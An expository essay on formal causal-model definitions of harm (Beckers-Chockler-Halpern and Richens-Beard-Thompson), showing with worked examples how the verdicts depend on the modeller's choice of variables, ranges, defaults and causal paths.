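# How Formal Verdicts of Harm Depend on the Choice of Causal Model

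## What a formal definition of harm needs before it can give a verdict

A formal definition of harm is a rule for determining, from a mathematical description of a situation, whether an event or action harmed someone and, in some versions, how badly. Philosophers have mostly defined harm in ordinary English and tested their definitions on short stories. In 2022 two teams of researchers published definitions that instead use causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that record what depends on what. Someone has to build a causal model of what happened before these definitions can give a verdict, and two people who agree about every fact can build different models and get different verdicts.

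Dissatisfaction with philosophical accounts of harm was part of the motive for defining it formally. In 2012, Ben Bradley called the existing accounts "a mess" and the notion itself a "Frankensteinian jumble". Johansson and Risberg report in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that he wanted it to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once invoked to explain burning. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the journal version of their 2022 conference paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) quote Bradley's complaint and argue that abandoning the notion has become harder to justify. People can rely on an informal grasp of harm, but autonomous systems have none, so whoever builds or regulates one needs the notion spelled out. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and stakeholders told the Commission that the word needed a definition.

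Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) approached the problem from machine learning in *Counterfactual harm*. Standard learning algorithms maximise a score that depends only on outcomes, such as how many patients survive or how much money comes in. People also care why those outcomes happened, and in particular whether the system caused a loss or the loss would have happened anyway.

### A causal model of a cold greenhouse

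A small invented case can introduce causal models. On a frosty evening Mara switches off the heater in Tom's greenhouse, and by morning his seedlings are dead. The heater also has a timer that would have switched it off soon afterwards if Mara had left it running, so the seedlings would have died anyway.

Three variables cover the story:

- $M$ is 1 if Mara switches the heater off, and 0 if she doesn't.
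- $T$ is 1 if the timer switches it off, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $D$ is 1 if the seedlings die, and 0 if they live.

A variable's range is the set of values it may take. All three ranges here are {0, 1}, though they don't have to be. A modeller who cared how many seedlings died could let $D$ run from 0 to 200.

Structural equations fix the value of each variable from the others:

$$M = U, \qquad T = 1 - M, \qquad D = \max(M, T)$$

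The timer can only switch off a heater that is still on, hence the middle equation. The last one makes the seedlings die if either Mara or the timer cuts the heat. $U$ stands for whatever led Mara to do it, perhaps the electricity bill. It is an exogenous variable, meaning that its value comes from outside the model, while $M$, $T$ and $D$ are endogenous: the equations determine them. The values of the exogenous variables in the situation under judgement make up the context. Here the context is $U = 1$, and the rest follows by working down the equations: $M = 1$, $T = 0$, $D = 1$. (This works because no variable feeds back into itself. Both teams' definitions keep to models without loops.)

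We can use an intervention to work out what would have happened if Mara had left the heater on. We replace the equation $M = U$ with $M = 0$ and leave the other equations alone. Then $T = 1$ and $D = 1$, which means the timer fires and the seedlings die. The equations run in one direction only, so forcing the timer to fire doesn't change what Mara decided, even though $T = 1 - M$ can be rearranged algebraically as $M = 1 - T$.

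Interventions can also be combined. If we set $M = 0$ and $T = 0$ together, the heater runs all night and the seedlings live. The model would never produce that pair of values without intervention, since the timer always fires when Mara doesn't act, but the equations still determine the outcome. Much of what follows depends on this.

### The counterfactual comparative account

Both formal definitions start from, or react against, the counterfactual comparative account in the philosophy of harm. In Johansson and Risberg's wording, an event harms someone if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the comparison explicit by asking whether she does better in the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) still describes this as the most popular account.

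To apply the test in a causal model, one changes the event's variable in a single intervention, recomputes the outcome, and compares it with the actual outcome. Lawyers call the causal half of this the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause if the outcome would have been different without it.

Tom would have lost his seedlings even if Mara had left the heater on, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that she did not harm him. Most people will find that hard to accept. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Bradley thought it one of two very serious problems for the account.

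His other problem is that the account counts too much as harm. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman only failed to do him a favour.

The phrase "had it not occurred" is also ambiguous. Johansson and Risberg describe a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, although he could have left Batman alone. He harmed Batman if we compare what he did with leaving Batman alone, but not if we compare it with spraying both eyes. An account in ordinary English can leave the choice of alternative vague, but a formal one has to specify it, and the two teams do so differently.

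### Actual cause

Beckers and colleagues repair the preemption problem by replacing the but-for test with something more discerning. They take it from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and rewrite it as a contrast between what happened and a stated alternative. Take a model and a context, an event $X = x$ with an alternative $X = x'$, and a result $\varphi$ with a contrasting result $\varphi'$ that is incompatible with it. Then $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$ if three conditions hold:

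- **AC1.** Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set $W$ of endogenous variables, possibly empty, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding every variable in $W$ at its actual value produces $\varphi'$.
- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal: no smaller part of the event would do the job alone.

AC2 is the main condition. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes it is also an actual cause. If $W$ has members, the test is whether the outcome would have been different with those other things held as they were. The set $W$ held fixed is called the contingency.

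In the greenhouse example, the timer never fired, so $T = 0$. If we hold $T$ at 0 and set $M$ to 0, the seedlings live. Mara's switching the heater off is therefore an actual cause of their death, although it is not a but-for cause.

Halpern's definition holds the other variables at their actual values because earlier versions, which he wrote with Judea Pearl, allowed other values, and this caused problems. In one example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. The original 2001 version allowed one to suppose that B had shot and C hadn't. The prisoner would then have died only if A had loaded B's gun, so A's loading it counted as a cause of the death, even though B's gun played no part in it. A 2005 revision blocked this result with an extra condition. Halpern's version avoids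 it more simply, by requiring that B's not shooting and C's shooting stay as they were or follow from the equations, so that the prisoner dies whatever A does.

The restriction reflects how people already argue about causes, by appealing to what actually happened. If asked why Mara is to blame for the cold and not the timer, they point out that she cut the heat before the timer could. The restriction also means that a model must include a variable whose actual value shows the causal route. If the modeller leaves that variable out, there is nothing to hold fixed.

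AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. If dropping a lit cigarette was enough to start a fire, then dropping it and sneezing does not count as the cause. AC3 matters more when either of two events would have been enough. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned the forest down, then in the plain three-variable model neither is an actual cause alone. The two together are, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that this or any other definition of actual cause is right, and that the most one can show is that it is useful.

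### The BCH definition: harm against a default utility

Causing an outcome is one thing and causing harm another. To get from the first to the second, Beckers and colleagues add to the causal model a variable $O$ for the outcome, a utility function $u$ that gives each value of $O$ a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility $d$, the level against which they judge the outcome. By the initials of its three authors this is the BCH definition. An event $X = x$ that led to outcome $o$ harms a person if:

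- **H1.** $u(o) < d$: the outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** There is a better outcome $o'$, with $u(o') > u(o)$, and an alternative $x'$ such that $X$ having the value $x$ instead of $x'$ actually caused the outcome to be $o$ instead of $o'$.

The event strictly harms the person if it also meets a further condition:

- **H3.** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would in fact have followed $x'$, with nothing held fixed.

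Let the seedlings' death have utility 0 for Tom and their survival utility 1, with survival as the default. H1 holds because 0 is below 1. H2 holds by the argument just given, with the timer kept at 0. H3 holds because the seedlings would in fact also have died if the heater had been left on, which is no worse than what happened, so Mara strictly harmed Tom.

H1 is meant for cases like the golf clubs. Robin has no claim on the clubs, so the default is that he doesn't have them. Not getting them leaves him no worse off than the default, so Batman's stinginess doesn't harm him. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set at the start of every season, then getting the clubs is a plausible default, and withholding them harms him. The verdict changes even though the variables and equations are the same in both stories. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a feature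 and give tipping as an everyday example. Withholding the same tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are expected income, but not in a European country where nobody counts on one.

H2 requires a better outcome $o'$, even though the actual outcome is already bad under H1, because the default may be unattainable. For example, some diseases can be cured only temporarily. If the default is a healthy life, a patient whose operation succeeds still ends up below it, and without H2's comparison the surgery would count as harming them.

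H3 matters only when the outcome without the act would have been even worse. Suppose the timer is faulty, and blows the fuse for the pond pump whenever it cuts off a running heater. If Mara had left the heater alone, Tom would have lost his fish as well as his seedlings. The three outcomes have utilities of 1 (no loss), 0.5 (seedlings only) and 0 (both). With the timer held at 0, Mara's act still causes the loss of the seedlings rather than no loss, so H1 and H2 hold. But the outcome that would have followed without her act is worth 0, less than the 0.5 Tom has, so H3 fails. Mara therefore harmed Tom, but did not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues expect cases of harm without strict harm to be rare, because they need at least three possible outcomes and a cause that works only under a contingency.

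The definition is therefore closer to the counterfactual comparative account than it looks. If H1 holds and the alternative would have left the person at a different level of utility, strict harm and the counterfactual comparative account give the same verdict about that alternative. Their verdicts differ when changing the event would not have changed the person's utility, and preemption is the standard case of this.

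Checking AC2 means searching through alternatives and through sets of variables to hold fixed, and the general problem is computationally intractable. Beckers and colleagues think this will seldom matter, since a policymaker can work with a simplified model of a few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that this doesn't apply to most machine-learning settings, since even their own minimal model of a drug's effect has a continuous range of doses. Simplifying the model also has a drawback here, because it means choosing which variables to leave out.

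### The RBT definition: harm against a default action

The RBT definition of Richens, Beard and Thompson stays with the counterfactual comparative account and makes it numerical. Where BCH sets a default level of utility, RBT names a default action $\bar{a}$, the thing against which to compare what the agent did. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$ that the action could not affect, and outcome $y$ followed. For outcomes that come in separate values, the harm is:

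$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Computing the harm takes three steps. The first uses what actually happened to narrow down the values of the exogenous variables, the hidden facts of the case. The second intervenes to set the action to $\bar{a}$ and runs the equations, which gives each outcome $y^*$ that might have followed instead, with its probability. The third takes the utility that the person would have gained in each outcome, counts it as zero where they would have lost, and averages the results using the probabilities.

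Suppose the greenhouse timer works on only 80 nights in 100, the default action is leaving the heater on, and the utilities are again 0 and 1. We can't tell whether the timer would have worked that night, because the heater was already off. So under the default action the seedlings would have had a 20% chance of living, and Mara's harm to Tom is 0.2. If the timer were perfectly reliable, the harm would be zero.

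Setting negative differences to zero keeps harms and benefits separate, so a benefit in one possible case can't offset a harm in another. A matching formula measures benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm, both calculated before acting, equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An ordinary utility maximiser will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ sets how averse to harm the system should be.

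They illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and refund the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade and will reduce or even cancel the investment, because its objective does not distinguish losses it caused from market swings. One that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

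The verdict in that example depends on the default action, which the two teams disagree about. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, they argue, yet the RBT harm is zero if prescribing the standard drug is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, and that any action does zero harm compared with itself. Compared with no treatment, they say, the prescription does cause harm. This reply resolves the counterexample, but it also means that we can't say whether the doctor harmed the patient until someone specifies the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one.

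Later papers treat the default differently. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps human experts make predictions, and its default is the expert working without the software. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no fixed default and defines harm between any two actions, so choosing the one that does better on average harms those individuals for whom the other would have done better. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critical paper that shares its main title with the one by Richens and colleagues, uses an example from tuberculosis treatment to show that comparing several treatments pair by pair, without a default, can produce an inconsistent ranking.

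Preemption is still a problem for the basic RBT formula, which, like the older account, assigns Mara no harm when the timer is reliable. For such cases Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal routes. In a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it, the routes are specified by a set $g$ of arrows to keep. When the action switches to the default, the change passes along the arrows in $g$, while the influence along every other arrow stays as it actually was. If $g$ leaves out the arrow from Mara to the timer in the greenhouse case, the timer behaves as if she had switched the heater off, even under the default action. It therefore never fires, the seedlings live under the default action, and the harm is 1.

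That is the same arithmetic as holding $T$ at 0 in AC2, but it isn't automatic. Under BCH, the search is automatic, and any contingency that yields a better outcome is enough. Under RBT, the modeller picks the paths, which Beckers and colleagues criticise as "a significant extra degree of freedom" for tailoring the result. The criticism is fair, but BCH gives the modeller a similar freedom in choosing the model's variables, since the search can hold only those variables fixed.

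### What the modeller supplies

Neither team claims that its definition picks its own inputs. Richens and colleagues list the model, the utility function, the default and, where wanted, the paths, and write that "it falls to the practitioner" to determine them, as it does for anyone who measures the effect of a medical treatment against a baseline. Beckers and colleagues do not expect a unique correct model, and think that reasonable people can disagree about these choices. What a causal model contributes, in their view, is that the disagreement has to come out into the open. The modeller has to settle five things:

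1. **The variables.** Which events does the model mention? The greenhouse model has a separate variable for the timer, and both BCH and path-specific harm relied on it to find that Mara did harm. Adding or removing a variable can change a verdict.
2. **Their ranges.** Mara either switches the heater off or leaves it on. A third value, in which she turns it down and disables the timer, would give both definitions another alternative to compare with.
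3. **The outcome variable.** The modeller decides what goes into the outcome and how much each version of it is worth, and to whom. Beckers and colleagues note that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child instead of the child's own.
4. **The equations.** That the timer would have fired is a claim about something that never happened, and the verdict leans on it. If a machine does the reasoning, the equations may be its own: *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of an AI agent's decision relative to the agent's internal model.
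5. **The baseline or the paths.** BCH needs a default utility. RBT needs a default action and, for path-specific harm, a set of causal routes. Beckers and colleagues can point to earlier work on how to choose variables and their values, but know of none on how to choose a default utility.

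## The heart attack and the cannonball: adding the events in between

In Bradley's example of preemption, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The ball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Bradley's intuition, which Beckers and colleagues share, is that the heart attack harmed Batman and the approaching ball is irrelevant. But the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, since he would have died even without it.

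In the greenhouse case, Tom's timer never fired, so the model had a variable with the value 0 that we could hold fixed. Here the cannonball does arrive, and this difference matters for the formal definitions. Philosophers call this late preemption, since the backup cause runs almost to completion and fails only because the effect has already happened.

### Heart attack, cannonball, death

The simplest model has three variables, each 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't: $H$ for the heart attack, $C$ for the cannonball hitting Batman and $D$ for his death. They are linked by

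$$D = H \lor C$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so Batman dies if at least one of the two events happens. In the story both do. Let being alive have utility 1 and being dead utility 0, with being alive as the default.

To apply the BCH definition, we set $H$ to 0 and look for a variable that keeps Batman alive when held at its actual value. The only candidate is $C$, but its actual value is 1, so the cannonball still kills him. The heart attack is therefore not an actual cause of his death and did not harm him. By the same argument, neither did the cannonball. If we set both $H$ and $C$ to 0, he lives, so the two events together are an actual cause of his death, and together they harmed him.

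Some philosophers would accept something close to this. Hanna argues that the heart attack was harmful only in some respect (pro tanto), not overall. Part of the argument draws on Neil Feit's idea that several events can harm a person jointly, since the heart attack belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future. Bradley concedes that if Batman had known he was about to die either way, he probably wouldn't have cared which event killed him, and thinks he would have been right not to. Hanna adds that he would have had reason to care if one death was more painful. But the cannonball belongs to the same group, so by this reasoning it harmed Batman in the same respect, even though it only hit his corpse. We can't use $D = H \lor C$ to say which event killed him, because the two events are interchangeable in it.

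### Adding what happened in between

Beckers and colleagues tell them apart with two more variables. $S$ is 1 if Batman dies of the heart attack, and $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him. Writing $\lnot$ for "not" and $\land$ for "and", the equations are:

$$S = H, \qquad K = \lnot S \land C, \qquad D = S \lor K$$

The heart attack stops his heart, and the ball kills him only if it hits while his heart is still beating. The top row of this table is what happened, and the other rows are the alternatives:

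| $H$ | $C$ | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row $K$ is 0 although $C$ is 1, because the ball hit Batman without killing him. The three-variable model could not represent that fact. Now we can hold $K$ at 0 and set $H$ to 0, which makes both $S$ and $D$ equal to 0. Batman lives in that case, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death. H1, H2 and H3 then hold for the same reasons as in the greenhouse example, so the heart attack strictly harmed him.

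The cannonball did not cause his death. Setting $C$ to 0 leaves $S$ at 1, and he still dies whichever other variables are held at their actual values. The cannonball is no longer even part of a cause, because the heart attack now qualifies by itself and AC3 therefore rules out the pair.

None of this depends on new information about how $H$ and $C$ affect $D$. In the table, $D$ is still 1 exactly when $H$ or $C$ is. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls such a model a conservative extension, meaning that it has extra variables but every relation among the old ones stays the same. Two people could therefore agree about the outcome of every combination of heart attack and cannonball and still disagree about whether the heart attack harmed Batman. Halpern also shows that, under an earlier definition of actual cause, a verdict can keep flipping as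 variables are added.

The arrow from $S$ to $K$ changes the verdict, because the heart attack kills Batman and also stops the ball from killing him. An extra variable without this arrow would not be enough. Suppose $K$ meant only that the ball hits Batman's body, so that $K = C$. Its actual value would be 1, holding it there would kill him, and the verdict would be the same as in the three-variable model. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) suggest a more general pattern, which they offer as an intuition and not as a theorem. Adding a new causal route can change a verdict, but they expect no change from adding a step to an existing route, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire.

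### Rocks and bullets

The five-variable model comes from a standard example in the literature on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have done the same. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, the model doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, and it fits a story in which both rocks hit at once equally well. Halpern and Hitchcock used the 2005 definition of actual cause, under which both throws are causes in this model. Under Halpern's later definition, neither throw alone is a cause. If the model also has a variable for each rock hitting the intact bottle, and an equation that lets Billy's hit only if Suzy's doesn't, Suzy's throw is a cause under both definitions and Billy's is not.

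Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that anyone who claims one event and not another caused an outcome needs a variable whose value depends on which event caused it. They compare this to a lawyer arguing that A's shot killed C and B's did not. The lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left, when B's would have entered from the right. The lawyer could also use the time of death, if B's shot would have killed C a few seconds later. In Batman's case $K$ is such a variable, since it is 0 if the heart attack killed him and 1 if the ball did.

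### One variable for what killed him

We could instead replace $S$ and $K$ with a single variable $F$, which is 1 if the heart attack kills Batman and 0 if the cannonball does. This satisfies the rule, because the value of $F$ depends on which event killed him. But both values of $F$ mean that Batman dies, so $D$ is 1 whatever we do to $H$ and $C$. The heart attack therefore no longer counts as a cause of his death in this model, and neither does the cannonball, or even the two together.

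Halpern and Hitchcock explain why the matching variable for the rocks fails. The values of a variable have to exclude each other in every possible situation, not only in the actual one. Exactly one rock hits the bottle in the story, but both could have hit it, or neither. Similarly, $F$ has no value for Batman surviving, or for the heart attack and the ball killing him together.

Adding the missing values doesn't restore the verdict, however, because the heart attack alone is still not a cause of Batman's death. Let $F$ range over "heart attack", "cannonball", "both" and "neither", which exclude each other and cover every case. Its actual value is "heart attack". If we remove the heart attack and hold $F$ at that value, Batman is dead by definition. If we let $F$ vary, the cannonball kills him.

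More fundamentally, we can't use $F$ to hold fixed that the ball didn't kill Batman without also holding fixed that the heart attack did. Halpern and Hitchcock likewise point out that to show Suzy's throw was the cause, we have to be able to intervene on whether one rock hits independently of whether the other does. For their courtroom evidence, a single variable for the side on which the bullet entered would fail as $F$ does, but separate variables for a wound on the left and a wound on the right would work.

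### Two robbers

The basic RBT measure, which Richens and colleagues call total harm, doesn't change when we add $S$ and $K$. If the default is no heart attack, the ball kills Batman instead, so his utility is 0 either way and the harm is zero. The calculation uses only the value that $D$ takes when $H$ is set to its default, and a conservative extension doesn't change that value. Total harm stays the same under this kind of remodelling only because it misses the preemption in every version.

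Path-specific harm can detect the harm if the model contains the right path. In the three-variable model, a single arrow runs from $H$ to $D$. Batman dies whether we keep or cut this arrow, so the harm is zero. The five-variable model has two paths from the heart attack to the death, one through $S$ alone and one through $S$ and then $K$. If we cut the arrow from $S$ to $K$, $K$ stays at 0. Batman then lives without the heart attack, so the harm is 1.

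An appendix to *Counterfactual Harm* works through a case of this kind. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. $A$ and $E$ are 1 if Alice and Eve respectively rob Bob, and $B$ is 1 if he still has his clubs:

$$E = \lnot A, \qquad B = \lnot(A \lor E)$$

The equations have the same form as those for the greenhouse, with Eve in place of the timer. If Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them, Alice's total harm is again zero, and her path-specific harm is again 1 if we cut the arrow from $A$ to $E$.

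Three variables are enough here only because $E$ records whether Eve actually robs Bob, and so serves the same purpose as $K$. If $E$ instead recorded Eve's decision to rob him, which she has made whatever Alice does, no arrow would run from Alice to Eve, and the harm would be zero on any choice of paths. Richens and colleagues also give a finer model, which separates the two robbers' decisions from whether each robbery takes place. In that model, they cut the arrow from Alice's robbery to Eve's. They regard the question about harm as essentially the same in both models, and they are right, but only because each model contains a path through Eve's robbery.

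### The bombed camp

Beckers and colleagues give a military example with the same structure. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp, but two camps lie close together and it has not clearly identified its target. One camp holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, so it bombs, and it hits the refugees. They would all have died anyway, but intuitively the drone harmed them.

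If the model has variables only for the bombing, the planned attack and the deaths, the bombing alone did no harm under BCH. The bombing counts as harmful if we add a variable, whose actual value is 0, for whether the rebels' attack kills the refugees.

The choice can also affect what a drone does in the first place. Suppose it uses the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues, with holding fire as the default. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is the refugee camp, and let the utility be 1 if the refugees live and 0 if they die. They certainly die if the drone does nothing, so bombing has an expected utility of $1 - p$ and holding fire has 0. The expected total harm of bombing is zero, so a drone that penalises total harm bombs whenever $p$ is below 1. If it penalises path-specific harm, leaving out the bomb's effect on the rebels, the expected harm is $p$. It then bombs only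 if

$$1 - p > \lambda p$$

At even odds, the drone holds fire for any $\lambda$ above 1. It then avoids killing the refugees itself but gives up their only chance of survival. A path-specific measure that fits our judgement of the bombing afterwards may therefore be a poor guide to the decision beforehand.

### Why the order of events matters

The five-variable model need not assume the causal verdict it is supposed to show. Although "killed by the cannonball" is already a causal verdict, $K$ can stand for the ball hitting Batman while his heart is beating, which someone with a precise enough clock could check. Halpern considers a related worry about the rocks, that the equations build in the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first. He replies that the analysis would not change if the context settled the order instead, or if the modeller used separate variables for different times.

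A harder test is to build the model the other way round. Let $V$ be 1 if the heart attack strikes before any cannonball has hit Batman, and use these equations:

$$V = H \land \lnot C, \qquad D = C \lor V$$

This model is also a conservative extension of $D = H \lor C$. When $H$ and $C$ are both 1, $V$ is 0, and holding it at 0 makes the cannonball the only cause of death. The algebra is as good as before, but the model doesn't match Bradley's story. The heart attack struck before the ball did, so $V$ should be 1. In the original five-variable model, $K$ is correctly 0. The stated order of events justifies choosing that model over this one.

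When two events happen at the same time, their order cannot show which one was the cause. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example, in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start the fire. With one extra variable, for a match without lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause. By symmetry, a variable for lightning without a match would make the match the only cause. With variables for all three possibilities (lightning only, match only and both), each event is a cause on its own. Halpern considers this a feature of his definition, because the choice of variables reflects which differences the modeller cares about. This dependence on the modeller is less reassuring when the question is who or what did the harm. If the heart attack and the cannonball had struck Batman at the same instant, a modeller could have blamed either one, each of them separately or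 only the two together, without getting any fact wrong.

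## The self-driving car that hits the fence: which options count as possible

A modeller can change the verdict on the heart attack by adding variables. Giving an existing variable an extra value can also change a verdict. If the variable represents what somebody did, its possible values are the things they could have done, and people often disagree about which actions to include.

Beckers and colleagues begin their paper with a disagreement of this kind. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react. So the car steers into the roadside safety fence, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car, and both drivers would have had much worse injuries. Bob claims that the car harmed him. He says that if it had alerted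 him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the obstacle and swerved back without injury.

Nobody disputes what the car did or what injuries Bob has. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to Bob being unhurt, which they treat as the default, 0.5 to the car hitting the fence, and 0 to it hitting the stationary car.

### Three models of the crash

The simplest model has three variables. $C$ is 1 if there is a stationary car in the way. $F$ is 1 if Bob's car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. $O$ is the outcome for Bob, with the utilities as its values. The car steers into the fence only when something is in the way, so the equations are:

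$$F = C, \qquad O = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } F = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } F = 0 \text{ and } C = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } F = 0 \text{ and } C = 0 \end{cases}$$

In the context, $C = 1$, so $F = 1$ and $O = 0.5$. H1 holds because 0.5 is below the default of 1. For H2, we set $F$ to 0 and look for a better outcome. The only other variable we could hold fixed is $C$, but it is 1 either way. Bob's car therefore hits the stationary one, and $O = 0$. That is worse than what happened, so H2 fails and steering into the fence did not harm Bob.

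Beckers and colleagues use a larger model, because the story has the same structure as the cannonball case: hitting the fence prevents the other collision. They add $\mathit{FH}$, which is 1 if the car hits the fence, and $\mathit{CH}$, which is 1 if it hits the stationary car:

$$\mathit{FH} = F, \qquad \mathit{CH} = C \land \lnot \mathit{FH}, \qquad O = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \mathit{FH} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathit{FH} = 0 \text{ and } \mathit{CH} = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } \mathit{FH} = \mathit{CH} = 0 \end{cases}$$

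This is a conservative extension of the first model. If we hold $\mathit{CH}$ at its actual value of 0 and set $F$ to 0, the car hits nothing and $O = 1$. H2 now holds, so steering into the fence harmed Bob. But if we set $F$ to 0 and hold nothing fixed, then $\mathit{CH} = 1$ and $O = 0$. H3 fails, so the harm is not strict.

This contingency is odder than the one in the greenhouse. Holding the timer at 0 there described a timer failing to fire, which can happen. Here we have to imagine a car that drives straight at an obstacle and doesn't hit it. Neither of the car's two options could have brought that about, so it is hard to see what Bob could complain about. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could admit to harming Bob and still claim to be justified. They point out that whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly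 harmed them. Here the alternative was to do nothing and let Bob crash.

The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg consider a case of essentially the same form and conclude that there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues disagree, and say they can't reconstruct the reasoning because the three philosophers never define causation. The three may have had something like the three-variable model in mind, since it gives the same answer.

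In both models, the car can only steer or do nothing. Bob wants a third value, $F = 2$, for alerting him. Beckers and colleagues don't write out the equations for this version, but we can keep those for $F$ and $O$ and change the other two:

$$\mathit{FH} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathit{CH} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C = 1 \text{ and } F = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

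If we set $F$ to 2, both collision variables are 0 and $O = 1$. We don't have to hold anything fixed, so the contingency is empty. H3 holds because 0.5 is less than 1, so the car strictly harmed Bob. The two collision variables are no longer needed, because adding the third value of $F$ to the three-variable model, with $O = 1$ when $F = 2$, would change the verdict from no harm to strict harm.

Bob's claim about his driving is part of the equation for $\mathit{CH}$. If he is wrong and would have hit the stationary car anyway, then $\mathit{CH}$ is also 1 when $C = 1$ and $F = 2$. Alerting him then leads to an outcome of 0, and the verdict is again harm but not strict harm.

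| Model | Alternative | Held fixed | Bob's utility then | Bob's utility with nothing held fixed | Verdict on steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, steering and outcome | Do nothing | Nothing that helps | 0 | 0 | No harm |
| Two collision variables added | Do nothing | $\mathit{CH} = 0$ | 1 | 0 | Harm, not strict |
| "Alert Bob" added, Bob right | Alert Bob | Nothing | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |
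| "Alert Bob" added, Bob wrong | Alert Bob | $\mathit{CH} = 0$ | 1 | 0 | Harm, not strict |

In every row, the presence of the stationary car strictly harmed Bob, because without it his car would have driven on and he would be unhurt. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, so a stationary car's presence can harm someone just as a forest fire can.

A numerical measure of harm can miss the difference between the second and third rows. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) turn their definition into such a measure in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*. For each contrasting outcome, they take its utility or the default utility, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome. The harm is the largest result. They leave out H3 for simplicity, on the grounds that it rarely matters, but here the omission changes the scores. The measure gives 0 for the first row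 and 0.5 for each of the others, so a car that took Bob's least bad option scores the same as one that ignored a safe way out. They mention that one could set the harm to zero whenever H3 fails. With that change, the second and fourth rows drop to 0 and the third stays at 0.5.

### A rescue and a broken arm

Beckers and colleagues vary a range in one other, older example. Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, accidentally breaking it. Did the rescue harm Betty?

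The question comes from a debate about wrongful life suits, in which a child, typically one with a congenital disability, seeks damages for the burdens of having been created. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Joel Feinberg compared holding the parents or doctors liable to holding a rescuer liable for breaking the arm of someone she saves from drowning. Feinberg thought the break was not genuinely harmful, because the benefit of the rescue outweighed it. Beckers and colleagues take their version, in which Betty is the person rescued, from Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), and report that Shiffrin thinks the rescue did harm Betty.

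Let $P$ be 0 if Veronica leaves Betty in the river and 1 if Veronica pulls her out and breaks Betty's arm. If those are the only values, Betty either drowns or survives with a broken arm. The only alternative to the rescue is worse for Betty, so the rescue did not harm her, whatever the default is.

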